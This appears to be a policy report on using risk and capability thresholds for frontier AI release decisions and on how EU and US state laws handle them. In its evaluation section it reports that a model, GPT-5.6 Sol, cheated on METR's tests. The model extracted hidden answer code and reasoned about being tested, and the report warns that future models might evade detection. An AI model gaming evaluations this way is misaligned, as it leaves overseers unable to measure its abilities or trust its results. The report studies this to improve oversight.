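One remedy, suggested by Koessler and colleagues, is to split the risk estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with planning, and others how much it helps with acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Someone who estimates only the help with acquisition doesn't know what answer would bring the total risk below the threshold.

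Splitting a risk estimate into steps and giving each step to a different assessor doesn't remove a bias that the assessors share. If five assessors each give a probability that is 10% too low, and the company multiplies the five together, the result is 41% too low. The company also chooses the assessors and the steps. It should therefore decide in advance how many estimates to commission and how to combine them, and keep a record of all of them, so that it can't quietly pick the lowest.

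The same separation works for indirect use. Different people should set the capability threshold, run the tests and judge the safeguards, and none of them should report to the person responsible for the launch. The company also needs to decide the scoring rules before the tests begin.

Outside reviewers can find problems that a company might prefer not to publicise. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working on a task), and information about internal incidents. METR reported that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software.

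However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said that both organisations informally understood this review to be only for protecting confidential information, and that METR had not changed its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A reviewer in this position can help an honest company find its mistakes, but it could constrain a dishonest one only if it had the right to publish its main conclusion without the company's permission.

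The surveyed experts preferred that accredited third parties check whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.28), but also gave some support to companies checking for themselves (0.79).

### Are capability evaluations more reliable than risk estimates?

Koessler and colleagues recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds because the results of model evaluations were "significantly less uncertain" than risk estimates. Experts surveyed in 2024 agreed about equally that unreliable risk estimation makes risk thresholds hard to use (1.23) and that the limitations of evaluations make capability thresholds hard to use (1.21). These scores don't show which problem respondents thought was worse. Private-sector respondents worried less about evaluations (0.67) than everyone else did (1.46).

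METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of the premise. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of doing the work. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it scored these attempts:

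| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a company had set a capability threshold of 50 hours, the model would be below it by the standard method, even at the top of the interval. By either of the other methods, METR's central estimate would put the model above it.

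Capability evaluations used to be more precise. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper bound was less than five times the lower. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper bound is eight times the lower by the standard method and almost 900 times if METR leaves out the cheating. In Righetti's interval for the risk of a bioterrorist epidemic, which seemed very wide, the upper bound was about 90 times the lower. These quantities are different, but it is no longer safe to assume that a capability measurement will be more precise than a risk estimate.

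How a company should score cheating on an evaluation depends on the risk it is assessing. If a model finds and exploits a flaw in its test, a company worried about cyberattacks has good reason to count that as a success, because the skill is useful to hackers. A company worried about automated AI research has good reason to fail a model that copies the answer to a research problem, since the model hasn't done the research. A company therefore still needs its risk model to interpret the evaluation after it has set the capability threshold.

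METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of others. The conclusion may well be right, but METR reached it by weighing several kinds of evidence, much as an expert would when estimating risk.

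Test scores are also less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of openly available models, found only weak links between a model's ability to detect a test, changes in its behaviour, and how easily researchers could control its internal signal of being tested. This finding is tentative because the study examined changes in behaviour in depth for only one model. If it holds more widely, a company can't use how often a model recognises tests to apply a standard correction to its scores.

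If a model completes a task legitimately, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may not have tried, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Evaluations are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

This is one reason developers now say they "cannot rule out" an ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited only preliminary evidence about the model, but later evaluations showed the caution was justified. However, if staff can't rule out a dangerous ability in any new model, every model will count as having crossed the threshold, and the threshold will no longer help distinguish between them. The release decision will then depend on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is a question about residual risk.

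These problems also weaken direct use, because a risk estimate relies on evaluation results. In the worked example's table, a model that can complete 5-hour hacking tasks adds 0.5 points of risk, and one that can complete 40-hour tasks adds 3 points. If a company knew only that a model was somewhere in that range, its risk estimate would span a factor of six, even before accounting for uncertainty about the number of attackers.

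Evidence about behaviour is also hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. A company could therefore be wrong to lower its risk estimate because it saw less misconduct.

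The case for indirect use still weakens more than the case for direct use, because reliability was the main reason to prefer indirect use. The original comparison was also incomplete, because a company that relies on a capability threshold faces both possible error in the test and uncertainty in the risk estimate used to set the threshold.

Direct use has an advantage when a model's abilities are unclear but its safeguards are strong. With safeguards that ensure only 10% of attempts get useful help, the model in the example adds 0.1 points of risk if it can complete 5-hour tasks and 0.6 points if it can complete 40-hour tasks. Both are within the 1-point limit, so the company can release the model without finding out which is true. This wouldn't work if the model might be far more capable than that, because it could raise attackers' success rate beyond what the safeguards were designed for.

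The evidence from 2026 therefore undermines the case for basing deployment decisions on a capability test alone, but it doesn't support replacing capability thresholds with risk estimates.

### Three ways to combine them

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds both directly and indirectly, so that a direct risk estimate can show when a capability threshold is set at the wrong level or out of date. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to use different thresholds together as an open question. At least three designs are workable.

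A developer can use a capability threshold to decide which models need a full risk estimate, then compare those models' residual risk with a numerical limit. Staff should treat a model as over the capability threshold unless they can show it is below. Google's framework already has two similar steps, but the second has no numerical limit.

This design suits a developer when most of its models are clearly too weak to be dangerous, because it can skip estimating those models' risk. METR still considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss-of-control risk from current models, but expects behaviour to matter more as models improve. The design will save less work as more models cross the threshold. It also fails if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, so the risk team should be able to demand a risk estimate for any model.

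**Capability threshold, with a periodic risk estimate.** A developer can make individual release decisions with a capability threshold and use a direct estimate every six months to check that the threshold still works. Suppose a model on sale raises attackers' success rate from 0.1% to 0.17%, which is below the threshold of 0.2%. With 20 attempts a year, half of them with the model's help, it adds 0.7 points of risk. At the next check, the company learns that criminals now make 30 attempts a year and get help with 70% of them:

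30 × 0.7 × (0.17% − 0.1%) = 1.5 percentage points a year

The model now exceeds the limit of 1 point. Solving for the success rate again gives a new threshold of about 0.15%, which corresponds to 5-hour tasks instead of 10-hour ones. The company has to apply the new threshold to both the model already on sale and future models.

This design suits a developer that releases many small updates and can't spend weeks estimating the risk of each. Its weakness is the gap between checks, so the triggers for an early revision are especially important.

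A developer can apply both tests and review any model that fails either one. This catches more dangerous models than using one test alone, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose each test misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, only 9% of dangerous models pass both, but 19% of safe models go to review. If both tests rely on the same benchmark, they will tend to miss the same models, and the share of dangerous models that pass both could stay close to 30%. The risk estimate should therefore also draw on other evidence, such as records of misuse or trials with human participants.

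The extra reviews are easiest to justify for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, and for models much more capable than any the company has released.

### Who decides when the results disagree

A company that uses both tests needs to decide in advance what to do when they produce different results, or managers can choose whichever result is more convenient. A sensible default is to follow the stricter result until someone explains the difference.

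| Capability test | Risk estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Within the limit | The usual managers approve the release. |
| Above the threshold | Within the limit | An internal safety committee may approve the release once independent reviewers confirm that the safeguards work as well as the estimate assumes. |
| Below the threshold | Above the limit | The release waits while staff look for the cause. Only a committee of the board may override the hold. |
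| Above the threshold | Above the limit | The company strengthens the safeguards or narrows the release, then estimates the risk again. |

The second row may not be a real contradiction, because good safeguards can make a capable model safe enough. The third row is more worrying, because either the capability threshold is too loose or the risk estimate is too high. Staff can investigate by checking the threshold's assumptions and asking a second group to repeat the estimate.

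Under these rules, an unreliable estimate can delay a release but doesn't determine whether it happens. The review should have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that an unreliable estimate can't block a useful model indefinitely. If the deadline passes without an explanation, the board committee has to decide.

Companies have usually given these decisions to executives. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI's November description of its process says only that the advisory group "may" review judgements about whether protections are sufficient. Under Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to proceed, then informed the board and the Long-Term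 Benefit Trust before going ahead.

When the direct and indirect tests agree, executives may be the right people to decide whether to release the model. When the tests disagree, a board committee is a better choice, because executives have the most to gain from choosing the more convenient result. The committee's members may know less about the technology and may have a financial interest in the company, so they should get a written opinion from an independent reviewer. Before approving a release, they should record which result they rejected, why, and what evidence would change their minds.

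OpenAI acknowledges that interpreting even shared safety standards will require some judgement, and the same is true of these rules. A record of past disagreements would at least let the board check that judgement. If the committee has overridden ten risk estimates and no capability tests, either the estimates are consistently too high and the company should fix its risk model, or the committee is ignoring them.

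## Writing and enforcing the rule as a regulator

A company that sets its own release rules can also change them. A regulator can prevent this by writing part of the process into law, but it has to decide whether the law should set the acceptable level of risk, the capability thresholds or both.

### One duty in three forms

In the worked example, a release may add at most 1 percentage point to the annual chance of a criminal cyberattack that does $1 billion or more in damage. A regulator could turn this limit into a legal duty in three ways:

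- A risk-limit duty: no developer may release a model unless it has shown that the release stays within the limit.
- A derivation duty: every developer must set capability thresholds and safeguards that keep its releases within the limit, and must follow them.
- A fixed-threshold duty: no developer may release a model that can complete hacking tasks that take a professional 10 hours, unless its safeguards hold the share of criminal attempts that get useful help to 10%.

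The risk-limit duty requires direct use of the risk threshold, while the derivation and fixed-threshold duties require indirect use. Each developer converts the risk threshold into capability thresholds itself under the derivation duty, whereas the regulator does this once for all developers under the fixed-threshold duty.

| | Risk-limit duty | Derivation duty | Fixed-threshold duty |
|---|---|---|---|
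| What the developer submits | A risk estimate for each release, with the evidence behind it | Its risk model and capability thresholds, then test results for each release | Test results for the model and its safeguards |
| What the regulator must be able to check | Every factor in the estimate, including the number of attackers | The conversion from limit to thresholds, and the tests | The tests |
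| Who has to correct an error in the risk model | The developer | The developer, or both if the regulator approved the thresholds | The regulator |
| How the rule changes | The developer updates its estimate, and the limit rarely moves | The developer revises its thresholds, and the regulator reviews the revision | The regulator amends the thresholds |

The three duties differ in who has to notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose criminals turn out to make 40 attempts a year, not 20. Under the risk-limit duty, a release that seemed to add 0.6 points of risk now adds 1.2, so the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Under the derivation duty, the developer has to lower its threshold from 10-hour tasks to 5-hour tasks. Under the fixed-threshold duty, the regulator has to amend the threshold. Until it does, a developer can go on selling an unprotected model that completes 8-hour tasks, even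 though the model adds more than 1 point of risk. If attempts instead fall to five a year, developers under the fixed-threshold duty have to keep paying for safeguards that the risk limit no longer requires.

A regulator's mistake also affects every developer at once. Developers' own mistakes will differ, but criminals can choose whichever model has the loosest threshold.

A regulator can't enforce the risk-limit duty, which looks the strictest, by waiting to see whether an attack happens. In the worked example, the chance of a billion-dollar attack is 2% a year without the model, 3% with a model exactly at the limit, and 5% with a model that adds three times the permitted risk. In all three cases, most years would pass without an attack, and an attack would not prove that the developer had broken the law. The duty therefore has to apply to the estimate, so that a developer breaks the law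 by releasing a model without adequate evidence that its risk is within the limit. The regulator then has to define "adequate", including the baseline and statistic the developer must use.

The risk-limit duty has the advantage of leaving developers free to choose their safeguards. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds avoid locking in safety measures prematurely. If a regulator writes identity checks into law, it has to amend the law when somebody invents a better safeguard.

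When developers must derive their thresholds from the legal limit, most of the argument about attackers no longer happens at each release, and the regulator can compare developers' risk models. If two developers start from the same limit, but one sets its threshold at 5-hour tasks and the other at 40-hour tasks, the regulator can ask which assumptions caused the difference.

### Who should choose the acceptable level

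Norway's petroleum regulations require each operator to set its own criteria for accepting the risk of major accidents. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) analyzed this practice with expected utility theory, which values a decision by weighting each outcome by its probability. They concluded that criteria set by industry would not generally serve society, and that public authorities should set them instead.

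In the worked example, the company's safeguards cut the added risk from 3 points to 0.6, which prevents at least $24 million of expected damage a year. If the safeguards cost $10 million a year, society gains from them. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, they save it just $2.4 million. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore set a risk limit loose enough to meet without the safeguards.

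Koessler and colleagues also call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, although they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. There are three main objections to giving public authorities this job.

Regulators may lack the expertise to write and enforce the rule. In July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned, in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of tracking developments in frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage risks from frontier AI, so regulators can't copy an accepted method either.

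Regulators also revise rules slowly. The same experts suggested reviewing the EU rules about every two years, while developers often replace their models within months. The experts had assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years.

Regulators' limited expertise and the slow pace of revising rules are good reasons not to write capability thresholds into law. These problems matter less for a limit on risk, because deciding how much harm the public should tolerate does not require much knowledge of language models, and the answer need not change with each new model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, for example, date from 1986.

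Disagreement over benefits is harder to answer. A model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers may also help the hospital fix them, and people can reasonably disagree about how much added risk that benefit justifies. The developer's home country also gets most of the jobs and tax revenue, while an attack could happen anywhere. Public authorities have disagreed even about older industries. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reviewed seven EU countries and found significant differences in the criteria they applied to industrial accidents.

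But this disagreement remains if developers make the choice instead, and they are the people who gain most from a release. A regulator can at least consult the public before it sets a limit, as the American nuclear regulator did, and publish its reasons.

### Who knows what

Setting the limit is a separate job from estimating the risk. An estimate requires developers' knowledge of their models and users, as well as governments' often secret knowledge of attackers and vulnerable targets.

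The missing information can decide whether a model passes. In the worked example, a developer with its safeguards in place would estimate 0.3 points of added risk if it assumed 10 attempts a year, and 1.2 points if it assumed 40. An intelligence agency might know which figure is more accurate, but the developer has to guess and has an incentive to guess low.

A regulator could therefore supply the figures that don't depend on the model, such as the number of attempts and their success rate without AI. It could share these figures with developers without revealing the intelligence behind them. Each developer would add its own figures for how much its model helps and how many criminals its safeguards stop. Two developers with identical models and safeguards would then get the same result, and neither could pass by assuming there were fewer criminals.

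Developers also have to send information to the regulator. A developer sees misuse only on its own service, while a regulator that receives reports from every developer can notice a criminal group moving between services. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours. But these reports cover only serious incidents, so they would miss most of the failed attempts that a regulator would need to count.

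### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

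A company that has signed the safety chapter must do the following before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Build a risk model for each one, and estimate the probability and severity of harm.
3. Compare the result with acceptance criteria that the company has already described and justified in its safety framework, leaving a safety margin.
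4. Proceed only if it determines that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict the release, then assess the risks again.

The acceptance criteria for the four compulsory risks must include "systemic risk tiers", levels "defined in terms of model capabilities". A company may also use risk estimates or measures of behaviour to define a tier. Each tier must be measurable, and the company must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. In the glossary, a tier corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk, so the Code requires something close to the derivation duty.

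However, the Code does not set the limit from which to derive the tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. They can still update their frameworks between releases if they record how and why.

The company does not have to state its limit as a number either. The Code accepts estimates that are "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and gives "moderate" as an example of a risk score. Koessler and colleagues found that qualitative risk thresholds were very uncommon in the regulation of other industries. Qualitative ratings also make it hard to judge overall risk, because nobody can add a "moderate" cyber risk to a "moderate" biological risk and compare the total with a limit.

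The Code also leaves the size of the safety margin open. The margin must be "appropriate" and take account of three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after testing, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. In the worked example, a company could set its threshold at 1.8 or 1.3 times attackers' normal success rate, depending on how cautious it wanted to be, and could probably defend either as appropriate.

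The Code combines indirect and direct use of risk thresholds. Companies must have capability tiers, but they must also estimate risk and make an overall judgement about whether it is acceptable. A company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable, but the company itself makes that finding. This rule covers development and internal use as well as release.

### How the Commission can enforce it

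The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a Portuguese trade agency's reprint of the Commission's announcement, the AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones. Under the Act, the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

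These powers are stronger than the limit they enforce. If a company decides that a 5-point increase in the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack is acceptable, the AI Office can't point to a figure in the Code that the company has exceeded. It would have to argue that the company hadn't justified its criteria or that its safeguards were inappropriate.

The AI Office does get a lot of evidence to support that argument. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it has to provide a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it used and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. In the worked example, one such condition might be criminals making more than 25 attempts a year. The report also has to include the results of relevant evaluations and, for each evaluation, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The signatory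 has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

Companies do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. The AI Office may therefore find a mistake only after customers have started using the model, which matters most for models with published weights.

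The Code partly protects outside reviewers. After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. METR had no such protection when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

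### California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

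This definition specifies severity precisely but not likelihood. One lawyer could read "material" as a 1% chance and another as 1 in 10,000. The definition identifies which risks a developer must address, but it does not forbid the developer from creating them.

An incident that reaches the definition's figures counts only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight. The worked example would therefore fall outside the definition if criminals planned and directed the attacks themselves and used the model as an assistant, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

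California's law is stricter about baselines. At least for information, it uses something close to a pre-AI baseline. A developer may disregard the risk from information only if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same help.

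Large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". They must therefore set capability thresholds, but they don't have to derive them from a risk limit. The word "could" also makes it easier for developers to ignore likelihood, a habit that Koessler and colleagues criticised.

SB 53 gets its legal force mainly from requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly and reasonably underestimates its model's risk therefore hasn't broken this rule, and the public bears the consequences of the error.

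Penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. It does not require the department to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the level of risk. Only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations.

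### New York

New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to limiting risk. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law dropped this ban and a requirement for annual independent audits.

The ban would have been a form of direct use, because it applied to the risk of deploying the model, not to the model's abilities. It set no numerical limit, so a court would probably have had to weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. This would have let the standard adapt to new kinds of risk without an amendment. But a developer couldn't have known in advance exactly how much risk the ban allowed, and two judges might have disagreed about it.

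A regulator could have made the ban clearer by publishing a figure above which it would presume a risk unreasonable. The amendment instead removed the ban, leaving New York with duties similar to California's, which concern what developers publish and report. Morrison Foerster notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

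The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a new state office authority to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). New York may therefore be able to update some requirements faster than California, where the legislature has to pass any changes to the law.

### Illinois

Illinois passed SB 315, the third state law of this kind, in July 2026. It largely follows the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must publish a framework, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state, but none of these duties sets a limit on risk.

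Illinois's main addition is that, from January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the results. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

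An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier.

The rules may change again before the first Illinois audit. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress from different parties introduced in July 2026. The bill would require risk-management frameworks and independent audits under a uniform national standard, which could override the state laws.

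### What an auditor can verify

Neither the EU Code nor any of the three state laws sets a numerical limit on risk. California's law comes closest, but it sets a number only for severity. An auditor therefore has to judge each developer against the standard that the developer chose.

Suppose three companies release identical models that each add 3 points of risk. The first company's framework permits at most 1 point, the second permits up to 5, and the third permits any risk that its executives consider "acceptable". An auditor would find that only the first company had broken its own rules, even though its limit was the strictest. At the third company, the auditor could confirm that the executives met and approved the release, but couldn't show that their judgment was wrong.

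This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. In California, the state can enforce a precise limit that a company publishes, while a company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards risks much less. Audits worsen the problem by making it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise.

Even so, an auditor can check many things without knowing the right level of risk:

- whether the company set its limit and thresholds before it saw the model's results
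- how many risk estimates it commissioned, and whether it used all of them
- whether testers gave the model good tools and enough attempts
- whether the company tested the same safeguards that it put on the market
- whether anyone overrode a result, and what reason they recorded

These checks would catch many of the ways a company can arrive at a conveniently low estimate. If the company has a numerical limit, an auditor can also repeat the calculation from the limit to the capability threshold, or ask a second group of experts to estimate the same factors from the same evidence. If the second group's answers fall far outside the first group's ranges, the company was too confident.

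The auditor would have more trouble checking the number of attackers, because there may be no good evidence for it outside government. If the regulator supplied this figure, both the estimate and the audit would be easier.

Staff may know about problems that an auditor can't find in the records, such as a manager who pressed them to lower an estimate. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and give directors quarterly summaries.

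Timing limits what audits can achieve. If a company releases a model every two months, an annual audit covers six releases, most of which have been on the market for months. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts in which 62% to 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits of models before deployment would effectively reduce that risk. Auditors would have access to test the model as well as review the company's paperwork. These audits could delay every release, so a regulator might require them only for models that cross a capability threshold.

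A regulator that isn't ready to choose an acceptable level of risk could still require developers to state theirs as a number, with the period, baseline and statistic, and to show how their capability thresholds follow from it. The second company would then have to defend its 5 points in public, and the third could no longer rely on the word "acceptable". The regulator would also see from the published limits how far developers differ, which would help it choose a common limit later. Some developers would probably choose limits so loose that they could never break them. The regulator should reserve the power to reject a limit, and commit to a date by which it will set its own.
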